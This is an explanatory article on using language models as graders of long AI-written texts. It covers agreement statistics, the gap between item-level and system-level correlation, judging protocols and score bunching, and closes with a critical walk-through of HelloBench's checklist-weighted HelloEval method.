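# Grading long AI-written texts with language models, and how closely the grades match human raters

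## Long texts, human ratings and measures of agreement

Language models can follow marking instructions to score a summary, story or research report, or to pick the better of two texts. Developers rely on these grades to compare models, because the models write far more text than anyone has time to read. To test how far the grades can be trusted, researchers usually have people rate some of the same texts, then measure how closely the two sets of ratings match.

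The long texts considered here run from several hundred to many thousand words and have no single correct wording. A program can mark multiple-choice answers against an answer key, but long texts have no such key. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, studied questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found no single correct answer to compare against, even when answers were only about a paragraph long. A question such as what causes traffic has many good answers, some built on analogies, and two good answers may not share a sentence. Longer texts are even harder to grade, because a report can be right on its first page and contradict itself on its fourth. The standard has therefore been the human rating, a score or preference from a person who read the text.

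### Counting shared words

Human ratings take time. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, put the effort of even a simple manual marking for one large summarization evaluation at over 3,000 hours. The cheap alternative was to let a program compare each text with a reference, meaning an expert answer to the same task, and count the word sequences they share. A sequence of *n* consecutive words is an n-gram. BLEU, which came out of machine translation in the early 2000s, starts from the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, Lin's package for summaries, turns this round and asks how much of the reference turns up in the candidate:

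$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also occur in the candidate}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

Lin's reference sentence, "police killed the gunman", has three two-word sequences. The candidate "the gunman kill police" contains one of them, "the gunman", so its ROUGE-2 score is 1/3, although it reverses who killed whom. "Officers shot the attacker dead" is a decent paraphrase, but the only word it shares with the reference is "the", so its ROUGE-1 score is 1/4 and its ROUGE-2 score is 0. BLEU's counts for the paraphrase are also low, with one matching word out of five and no matching pairs.

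Lin also proposed ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It accounts for word order but not synonyms, so the reversed sentence scores 0.5 and the paraphrase about 0.22. More references help somewhat, since each adds other acceptable wordings, but nobody could write enough to cover all the good versions of a ten-page report.

Krishna and colleagues showed that ROUGE-L can be a poor measure of answers to open questions. Repeating each question five times, without answering it, scored 20.0 out of 100, while RAG, an existing system that did try to answer, scored 16.1. The longest human answer to each question, measured against the other human answers, scored 21.2, and the team's own system scored 24.4. When volunteers compared that system's answers with human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's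 14%, and called the rest ties.

Other overlap metrics and the trained metrics that followed them were also unreliable. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) found that no automatic metric reliably matched human preferences across different kinds of answer pairs, and that picking the longer answer did as well as many of them. Iyyer's lecture slides, *Evaluating text generation* (2024), note that human translators also score low on BLEU. ROUGE and BLEU are now used mostly as baselines, for instance in the tests of HelloEval, a later method that weights checklist answers to match human scores.

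### Language models as judges

A judge model, or judge, is a language model used as a grader. The practice spread from 2023 onwards. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, were among the first to propose it as a substitute for human raters. They gave four language models and three English teachers the same instructions, stories and questions. Half of the 400 stories were written by people and half by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The teachers and the two stronger models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, rated the human-written stories higher on grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to the prompt. The two weaker models showed no clear preference, which helps explain why the practice did not spread until models improved.

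Cost and speed were further reasons to use language models as raters. A teacher charged US$140 to rate 200 stories, while text-davinci-003 cost less than US$5. Recruiting the teachers and collecting their ratings took over a week, while querying the model took a few hours.

Later that year, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its common name in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions, where ROUGE and BLEU were of no use and human votes were slow and expensive to collect. Their judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also valued the explanation a judge gives with its score.

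Eighty percent sounds like a lot. How much it means depends on how one counts.

### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same label. It is easy to understand, but chance alone can make it high. Suppose a human reads 100 reports and accepts 90, and a judge also accepts 90. If the judge picked its 90 at random, the two would still be expected to agree on 82 reports, with both accepting 81 and both rejecting 1.

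Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck. With $p_o$ for the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ for the share that chance would produce, given how often each grader uses each label,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the example, chance agreement is $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means the graders agree less often than expected by chance. When graders choose between two answers that win equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6.

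Kappa in this basic form suits labels. For scores on a scale, researchers mostly report a correlation, which runs from -1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line. It uses the actual distances between scores, so one extreme case can move it a good deal. Spearman's correlation throws the distances away and compares ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$, and there are $n$ texts,

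$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

This short form holds only when no two texts tie. If texts tie, each gets the average of their ranks, and the coefficient is Pearson's correlation on the ranks.

Kendall's tau works on pairs of texts. Count the pairs that both graders put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs they put in opposite orders ($D$). Tau-b, the usual version, also allows for pairs that only the first grader ties ($T_x$) or only the second ($T_y$):

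$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y)}}$$

Without ties, a Kendall's tau of 0.6 means the two graders order 80% of the pairs the same way. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's rho on the same data, so a tau from one study and a rho from another are not comparable.

Ties are common with judge models, which tend to answer in whole numbers. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, recorded a tie ratio of 0.45 for a GPT-4 judge on a scale of 1 to 5, and 0.22 for the same judge on a scale of 0 to 100. ("Meta-evaluation" is the testing of an evaluation method, usually against human ratings.)

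All of these measures take the human ratings as the yardstick, and people who disagree with each other make a poor one.

### Single texts and whole systems

A correlation also depends on which values are compared. In a hypothetical example, three systems, A, B and C, each respond to the same two prompts, producing six texts. Each system is a model or a particular set-up of one. A human and a judge score every text from 0 to 100.

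| Text | Human score | Judge score | Human rank | Judge rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, prompt 1 | 90 | 75 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A, prompt 2 | 70 | 95 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B, prompt 1 | 80 | 65 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| B, prompt 2 | 50 | 85 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| C, prompt 1 | 40 | 70 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| C, prompt 2 | 60 | 55 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 34, so for the six texts $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 34)/(6 \times 35) = 0.03$. With a correlation this close to zero, the judge is nearly useless for assessing individual texts.

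Averaged by system, the human's scores are 80 for A, 65 for B and 50 for C, and the judge's are 85, 75 and 62.5. Both rank A first, B second and C third, so every $d$ is 0 and $\rho = 1$. The same twelve scores can therefore be reported as showing either no agreement or perfect agreement.

There are two more ways to cut the data. Gao and colleagues define all four, and on the example they come out like this:

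| Grouping | What goes into the correlation | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Global | all six texts in one list | 0.03 |
| Input | the three systems on each prompt, then the average over prompts | 0.50 |
| Item | the texts of each system, then the average over systems | -1.00 |
| System | the three system averages | 1.00 |

Terminology is a mess here. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) has "sample-level" for what Gao and colleagues call input level. In the broad sense, item-level agreement is any agreement about individual texts, and system-level agreement concerns the ranking of systems after averaging. (The -1.00 is an artefact of size. Two texts per system can only yield 1 or -1.)

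Real data show the same gap, though it is less stark. Gao and colleagues averaged results over 30 datasets of summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. GPT-4 judges correlated with humans at about 0.92 by system, but only at 0.31 to 0.39 within systems, depending on the scale and on how many scores were averaged. The correlations for BLEU were 0.52 by system and -0.01 within systems, and those for ROUGE-L were 0.53 and -0.03. The judges date from 2024 and stronger ones exist now, but the figures explain why overlap metrics lasted so long. These metrics gave some information about which system was better, even though they gave almost none about which text was better. BLEU also did better by system in translation into English, where *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives correlations above 0.9 by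 system and below 0.5 by segment, which is roughly a sentence.

If a judge's score is the human score plus random error, averaging over 100 texts per system reduces the typical error to a tenth of that for a single text, without changing the real differences between systems. Averaging does not reduce consistent errors, such as a bonus for length.

There are two further reasons to be somewhat suspicious of high system-level correlations. First, they are easy to get when the systems differ a lot. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, kept only pairs of systems with similar ROUGE scores, which are common when someone compares a new system with the previous one. ROUGE's correlation with human judgments fell to near 0. Second, studies usually have few systems. With three systems, a judge that ranks at random gets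 a perfect Spearman correlation one time in six. The datasets of Gao and colleagues had between 5 and 16 systems. When they split the inputs into random halves and ranked 32 grading methods on each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.77 under global Pearson but only 0.49 under system-level Spearman.

A judge that ranks systems correctly is enough for choosing between two models, but filtering out bad reports one by one or grading a student's essay requires accurate grades for each text.

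How closely a metric matches human raters also depends on the quality being assessed. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, collects studies in which the same metrics track fluency and accuracy to different degrees, though the studies differ on which one the metrics track better.

### The right order and the wrong scores

Suppose a second judge reads the six texts that the human scored 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, and scores them 98, 96, 94, 92, 90 and 88. The judge ranks the texts in the same order as the human, so Spearman is 1. The paired scores also lie on a straight line, so Pearson is 1 too. Yet every score is too high, by 28 points on average. With a pass mark of 65, the human passes three texts and the judge passes all six. They agree on pass or fail for half the texts, as often as expected by chance, so kappa is 0.

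Correlation ignores any constant that a judge model adds to its scores and any uniform stretching or squeezing of the scale. Signed bias and mean absolute error can detect these differences. Signed bias is the average of the judge model's score minus the human score. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the two scores, regardless of which score is higher.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports both correlation and error for two small open models. LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.275 with human scores, were 23.04 points too high on average, and had a mean absolute error of 27.71. Qwen2.5-7B did better on all three measures, with a correlation of 0.340, scores 9.54 points too high on average, and a mean absolute error of 18.64. The two models' scores correlated much more strongly with each other (0.531) than with the human scores,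 so agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that either is right.

Language models can grade higher or lower than human raters, and they can understate the differences between texts. The teachers whom Chiang and Lee hired gave the human-written stories 3.78 out of 5 for likability and the GPT-2 stories 2.59. ChatGPT gave lower scores, 2.44 and 1.59. The scores from text-davinci-003 were higher, 3.99 and 3.84, and in the same order as the teachers' scores, but the gap was only 0.15, compared with the teachers' 1.19. Chiang and Lee argue that the absolute numbers do not matter as long as the same evaluator rates every system. That is reasonable for ranking systems, but not for setting a threshold or measuring how much better one system is than another.

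Some studies therefore apply two tests. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and 27 of those 36 also passed a second test that compared their kappa with the average among humans. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, likewise recommends interpreting correlation and label agreement separately.

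## How a language model produces a grade

To grade a text, a judge model reads a prompt and writes a reply. A prompt for grading one answer to an open question might look like this:

```
TASK       Read a question and one answer. Rate how coherent the answer is.
CRITERION  Coherence: each sentence builds on the ones before it, and the
           answer keeps to its subject.
SCALE      1 = a heap of unrelated statements, 10 = clear from start to end
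QUESTION   {question}
REFERENCE  {expert answer, if there is one}
ANSWER     {text to grade}
OUTPUT     Explain your judgement in a few sentences. Then write "Score:"
           and a whole number from 1 to 10.
```

A program fills in the braces, sends the prompt to the model and gets back a few sentences ending in a score, such as "Score: 7". It then extracts the number, which *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) did with a few simple rules. The program also needs a rule for scores that aren't on the scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 2,377 student essays, some of them on a scale that allowed only multiples of 40. When a judge answered 100, the program recorded 80.

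The model writes its reply one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time, and each token depends only on what came before it. An explanation can therefore influence the score only if it comes first. Many prompts still ask for the score first, so the explanation justifies a score already given. The prompt in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) asks for the scores of two answers on the first line and an explanation on the next, and includes warnings against favouring the longer answer or being swayed by the order of the answers.

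Earlier scores influence later ones in the same way. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries on four qualities in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and for factual consistency with the article correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. Scoring each quality in a separate call costs more but reduces the problem. In Sunkavalli's test, separate calls halved the extent to which a judge's sub-scores reflected a single overall impression.

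### One text, two texts or many

The prompt above is pointwise, meaning the judge sees one text and scores it. With a pairwise prompt, the judge sees two texts and either picks the better one or scores each. With a listwise prompt, it sees several and ranks them.

| Protocol | Calls for *N* texts | Calls for 20 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | $N$ | 20 |
| Pairwise, every pair once | $N(N-1)/2$ | 190 |
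| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | $N(N-1)$ | 380 |
| Listwise | 1, if all the texts fit in one prompt | 1 |

Long texts widen the difference in how much text the judge has to process. Comparing every pair of 20 reports in both orders sends each report to the judge 38 times. Listwise grading sends each report only once, in a single call, but if each report is 5,000 words, the prompt is 100,000 words long.

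Many judges favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so each pair is judged in both orders. Calling a tie when the two verdicts conflict discards information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, instead averaged the probabilities that the judge gave each verdict in the two orders, then picked the most likely verdict. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 56.7% to 73.1%.

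Pairwise verdicts still have to become a ranking. Counting wins works if every text meets every other. The Bradley-Terry model also copes with missing pairs. It gives each text $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that text $i$ beats text $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

If report A has a strength of 1.2 and report B a strength of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and A should win with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$. In practice only the wins are known, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. Because the model gives each text a single strength, it cannot represent a judge that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, although judges sometimes do this.

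Pointwise scores can come close to a ranking built from pairwise comparisons. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to human pairwise choices. On one dataset, pointwise scores from Qwen-2.5-72B had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with those strengths, compared with 0.85 for experts' direct scores.

The most accurate protocol seems to depend on the judge. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues got their best result from GPT-4o with pairwise choices (90.5%, against 88.0% for pointwise scores), but Llama-3.1-8B did better with pointwise scores (79.3%, against 74.2% for pairwise choices). They suggest that comparing two texts requires a stronger model. When GPT-4o ranked six chat answers directly, it got 86.8% of the pairs right on MT-Bench, about as many as with pairwise choices, though direct ranking was the most sensitive to order.

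*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) later found no significant difference between pointwise and pairwise judging in agreement with humans. Many models gave every reply the same pointwise score, which turns every pair into a tie and makes kappa 0. But Qwen 2.5 72B did vary its coherence scores, and they agreed with humans better than its pairwise choices did (a kappa of 0.353 against 0.245). Much of the appeal of pairwise judging may be that it forces a choice. However, it doesn't show whether the better of two reports is any good.

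### Using the probabilities behind the score

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Reading off the printed score keeps the chosen token and discards the rest. G-Eval, a method that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced in *G-EVAL*, uses them all. If $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_s s \, p(s)}{\sum_s p(s)}$$

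The original formula has no denominator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes one, which matters when the model puts some probability on tokens that are not scores.

Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 5, the judge gives answer A a 3 with probability 0.20, a 4 with 0.70 and a 5 with 0.10. For answer B the probabilities are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The likeliest score is 4 for both. The weighted scores are

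$$A: 3(0.20) + 4(0.70) + 5(0.10) = 3.9 \qquad B: 3(0.05) + 4(0.60) + 5(0.35) = 4.3$$

so the tie disappears.

Wang and colleagues compared the weighted average with the most likely score in 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set, and the average was more accurate in 92. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time on RewardBench, using the average raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of this improvement came from pairs where the most likely scores were tied. On a scale of 1 to 9, 35% of pairs were tied, and the weighted average picked the better answer in 69% of those.

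The method needs access to the probabilities, which some providers do not give. GPT-4 did not offer them in 2023, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each grade 20 times and used the frequency of each score in place of its probability. On news summaries, correlation with human ratings rose clearly for GPT-3.5 and slightly for GPT-4.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tried another version, which asks the model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. This worked well for choosing between two answers but much worse as a graded score, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

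### Reasoning before the score

Wang and colleagues found that asking a judge to explain itself before scoring often made it less accurate. When they used weighted averages to score answers, leaving out the explanation gave better accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. Once a judge has written that an answer is thorough but badly organised, that explanation nearly determines the score. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities on single answers fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it explained first, which left little spread for the weighted average to use. However, they tried only one explanation prompt per protocol and tested no reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

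Some models can run with or without this reasoning, which allows a fairly clean test of its effect. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, and the average computation relative to the plain prompt.

| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computation |
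|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| With a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| With a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| With seven graded examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| Three runs combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning switched on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Of the additions tested, letting the judge reason helped most overall and took little extra computation. But the gain was largest on reasoning tasks, where the judge can check an answer by working it out. Grading of ordinary chat barely improved, and on safety a rubric helped more.

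Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found much the same with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and three sets of answer pairs. The gains were concentrated in mathematics and coding, while on safety and knowledge questions reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In individual cases, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify steps and did harm when it led the judge into irrelevant considerations. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that read images as well as text, also found larger gains on verifiable problems than on open-ended answers. One model family, at around 30 billion parameters, got slightly worse at judging open-ended answers.

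The case for having a judge reason is therefore good when it has to check a calculation in a report, but weak when it has to decide whether a story is moving. The models tested were all fairly small open ones, and the strongest current judges may behave differently. The kind of reasoning may also matter. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) had a model infer reasoning that could have led to each human label, then used that reasoning to guide model raters. The raters' agreement with humans on subjective tasks improved significantly, though nobody could check whether the humans had actually reasoned that way.

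### More calls and more judges

The same judge can give the same text different scores. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges rate each answer ten times. They used some randomness in the choice of tokens, which is how people usually run these models. The most stable judges gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40 to 50% of the time.

Averaging several runs makes the score steadier, but does not necessarily bring it closer to the human score. Sunkavalli found that one or two runs were enough for a reproducible score, and that further runs did not bring the judges to human-level accuracy. The judges' errors were mostly consistent across runs, so averaging did not remove them. Some judges gave scores up to 219 points lower than others on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-4 rating summaries. Its average Kendall's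 tau with human ratings rose from 0.339 to 0.397 on a scale of 1 to 5, where averaging broke ties, but fell from 0.428 to 0.389 on a scale of 1 to 10. The single scores came from runs with no added randomness, which may explain the fall.

Different models make somewhat different errors, so using a panel of models can improve grades more than asking one model many times. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items from six test sets. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's, drops when one grader scores consistently higher than another. When items were graded from 0 to 5, the correlation between the six models' average and the human average was 0.853, compared with 0.816 for the best single model, GPT-4o.

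The gain is real but modest for six times as many calls. It also comes from a mix of tasks that includes easier ones, such as rating how similar two sentences are. The panel's agreement with humans was 0.582 on news summaries and 0.517 on chat answers. The models also disagreed with each other much more on these two tasks than the students did.

### Models trained to judge

Developers can train a model further on examples of graded texts instead of prompting a general one. Prometheus 2, an open model from 2024, is the best known of these fine-tuned judges. Selene 1, which has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and M-Prometheus followed in 2025. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists M-Prometheus as a multilingual successor.

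The training does help, at least for small models. In the pointwise tests of Wang and colleagues on MT-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 reached 81.6%, well ahead of Mistral-7B, a general model of the same size, at 74.0%. But Llama-3.1-8B, a newer general model that is only slightly larger, scored 81.5% with no such training. Girrbach and colleagues found that neither Prometheus 2 nor Selene 1 beat general models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Prometheus 2 also failed altogether when they asked it for a bare score in order to read the probabilities, because it did not follow the prompt. (It managed this for Wang and colleagues, so the wording probably matters.)

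General models have improved so quickly that, for many uses, training a specialised judge is not worthwhile in the long run. A team may still train one to save money or to have more control. A team that runs its own judge can keep it unchanged, while providers update or withdraw hosted models. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge halfway through the study.

### Why scores bunch near the top

Judges use scales unevenly. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for scores from 1 to 100, most scores fell between 70 and 100, with 90 and 95 especially common and 92 rare. Girrbach and colleagues found that the judges they tested often scored preferred answers above 8 out of 10, but some judges also gave rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8.

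The bunching of scores has several plausible causes. Most answers from current models are fluent and on topic, so they look good when graded alone, and some of the bunching is fair. Models have also learned from human writing, in which marks below 60 out of 100 are rare and round numbers are common, as Stureborg and colleagues point out. The bunching also varies by model. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that, when grading solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, Qwen3 judges gave scores close to 10, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used much of the range. Judges can also mark strong essays too low and weak ones too high, as those in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did.

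Squeezing a judge's scores uniformly into a narrow range does not change their correlation with human ratings, but rounding them afterwards lowers it. Suppose a judge's weighted scores for six texts are 9.4, 9.2, 9.0, 8.8, 8.6 and 8.4, in the same order as a human's ranking. Spearman's correlation is 1. Rounded to whole numbers, the scores become 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 8, and the correlation falls to 0.65, even though the judge put no pair in the wrong order. Noise also does more harm in such a narrow range, because a random one-point error is as large as the range itself.

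Girrbach and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score pairs of answers on a scale of 1 to 10. It gave the preferred answer a higher score in 61.2% of the pairs and gave both answers the same score in about 27%. On a scale of 1 to 5, about 42% of the pairs were ties. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a related pattern when models rated their confidence in their own answers. More than a third of the ratings were 10 out of 10, and the ratings predicted correctness better on tasks where they varied more.

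The evidence conflicts on whether a finer scale helps. Stureborg and colleagues got the best correlation with a scale of 1 to 10, ahead of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100. Li and colleagues tested three scales and found 0 to 5 the best and 0 to 10 the worst. The two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues allowed fractions, so a short scale did not force ties, and their measure depends on how closely the grades match the human numbers as well as the human order.

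Even the choice of a scale's end points can change the grades. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numeric ranges, then converted every score to a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini's own answers to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, averaged 97.4 when it scored them from 0 to 5 and 88.3 when it scored them from 0.3 to 0.7. Switching from the 0 to 5 range to another range moved an average of 20.7% of scores on writing tasks by more than 10 points, compared with 7.3% on a set of mathematics problems.

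## HelloEval, which weights checklist answers to match human scores

A single score from a judge model doesn't show how it balanced a long text's clear style against a missing fact, so HelloEval uses a checklist instead. The judge answers five to seven questions about the text, and a program computes a weighted sum of the answers. HelloEval sets the weights to match human scores, using 2,588 texts for which people answered the same questions and also gave an overall score.

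Que, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *HelloBench*, designed HelloEval for texts they considered too long for people or models to grade well in one step. A judge that cannot reliably score a whole story may still be able to tell whether it follows its prompt, which is closer to an ordinary reading-comprehension question. They claim that the method reduces human work and has "a high correlation with human evaluation", but in their own results the correlation is high for ranking models and low for grading single texts.

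### The 647 prompts

HelloBench, the set of prompts that goes with the method, covers five tasks and 38 subcategories.

| Task | Source of the prompts | Prompts | Subcategories | Questions per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | Quora, a question-and-answer site | 200 | 10 | 7 |
| Summaries | existing sets of news, blogs, academic articles, reports and meetings | 100 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
| Chat | WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots | 147 | 15 | 6 |
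| Text completion | short stories from Reddit | 77 | 3 | 5 |
| Writing from a prompt | mostly websites with ideas for stories, essays and screenplays | 123 | 5 | 5 |

Three annotators thought 86 to 89% of the prompts called for more than 1,000 words. The models often wrote less, and their summaries were only about 500 words long.

HelloBench's prompts may not represent real demand well. In *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared several such prompt sets with real users' requests for long texts. They found that HelloBench's prompts differed considerably from those requests, which they attribute to a narrow choice of tasks. Their evidence, a two-dimensional map of how similar the prompts are, is suggestive at best, but fewer than a quarter of HelloBench's prompts come from real conversations with a model.

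The scores that Que and colleagues published for 23 models in September 2024 are now out of date, and so are the length limits they found. GPT-4o scored highest, but it wrote an average of 1,368 words when asked for stories and essays of at least 16,000.

### Writing the questions

Each subcategory has its own checklist, except the ten open-question topics, which share one. The team first gathered criteria from earlier research. Five domain experts then read the prompts and added three to five criteria they thought important. Ten annotators voted on the merged list, and GPT-4o expanded the selected criteria into detailed yes-or-no questions.

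The questions are demanding, and some reward a particular taste. In the checklist for news summaries, a summary is supposed to count as inaccurate if it has even the slightest inconsistency with the article. The checklist for open questions includes whether the answer has at least 500 words and whether it looks human, with headings treated as a sign that it does not. Every checklist has a question about whether the text is flawless.

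Each checklist question is answered on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, even though it is worded as a yes-or-no question. A score of 0.75 means that the text meets most of the requirement but has minor faults.

### Fitting the weights

Five university students with a certificate in English rated the texts. The texts came from two strong models of the time, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, and two weak ones, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, so that the quality would vary. Each model responded to 647 prompts, for a total of 2,588 responses. For each response, a student answered the checklist and then gave an overall score from 0 to 10.

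Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the answers to the $n$ questions and $y$ the overall score. For each subcategory separately, a linear regression looks for the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that bring the sum

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

as close as possible to $y$, by making the squared gaps as small as it can over all the responses. The team required every weight to be at least 0.5, so that no question could count for almost nothing or count against a text. Then they rescaled the weights to add up to 100:

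$$w_i' = 100 \times \frac{w_i}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Rescaling preserves the order of the texts within a subcategory, but the final score no longer predicts the rating a person would give. For example, if the fitted weights add up to 9, the regression predicts a 9 out of 10 for a text with full marks on every question, but HelloEval gives that text 100.

The weights reflect what affected these students' scores, which is not always what should matter. For questions about health, being factually correct has a weight of 9.00, while being interesting or novel has 20.37. The students may still have cared about accuracy. If they found few errors or could not check the facts, their checklist answers about correctness would hardly vary, and the regression would have little variation from which to estimate a weight. HelloEval applies the same weight even to a model that gets medical facts wrong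 far more often than the four in the sample.

Some weights appear to have been set by the minimum of 0.5, which would produce equal weights after rescaling. In the chat subcategory for writing exam and survey questions, the third and fourth weights are both 5.26, and in the one for developing a curriculum they are both 5.83. If the weights follow the order of the questions, these two are for clarity and factual accuracy, and without the minimum the regression would have made them even smaller, perhaps negative.

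How well the weighted sums fit also varies by subcategory. $R^2$, the share of the variation in overall scores that the weighted sum reproduces, runs from 0.46 for creating characters to 0.97 for continuing a text in chat. The 0.97 is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems, because that subcategory has five prompts and so only 20 responses for fitting six weights. The subcategory for explanations has two prompts and eight responses, and six adjustable weights can come close to eight scores largely by luck. The fits for open questions and summaries are more reliable because each uses about 80 responses.

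Across all tasks, the five students' ratings correlated with one another at between 0.47 and 0.89, with an average of 0.70. Que and colleagues call this relatively high but do not say whether the ratings were checklist answers or overall scores. Oddly, the correlation falls steadily as two raters' assigned numbers get further apart, from 0.69 for the first and second to 0.47 for the first and fifth, although the numbering ought to be arbitrary. The team may have numbered the raters in an order that reflects a gradual difference in their standards, but they do not explain the pattern.

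Each student earned about 40 dollars, so the whole set of ratings cost about 200 dollars, or 8 cents per response. Even if the students split the responses evenly, with no overlap, each had 518 to read. The responses averaged roughly 1,000 words, which takes four minutes at an ordinary reading speed, so the reading alone would fill about 35 hours. The summaries also came with source documents of 3,000 to 6,000 words each. With that much to read for little more than a dollar an hour, the students probably did not check every fact that the questions asked about.

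### Scoring one news summary

Once the weights are set, GPT-4o answers the checklist in place of the students. A single prompt contains the task, the text and the whole checklist, with instructions to be very strict and to give a reason before each answer. Using one prompt saves money, but the judge's first answers may influence the later ones, as Stureborg and colleagues found when GPT-4 scored several qualities in one reply.

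Suppose the judge reads a news summary that is clear and accurate but leaves out a few details and could be better organised. The weights below are the published ones for news, and the answers are invented.

| Question | Weight | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it easy to understand? | 5.75 | 1.00 | 5.75 |
| Is it long and complete enough? | 18.83 | 0.75 | 14.12 |
| Is it accurate and unbiased? | 18.35 | 1.00 | 18.35 |
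| Does it cover all the important information? | 16.55 | 0.75 | 12.41 |
| Does it meet all the requirements of the prompt? | 20.50 | 0.75 | 15.38 |
| Is it flawless? | 20.03 | 0.50 | 10.02 |
| **Total** | **100.01** | | **76.03** |

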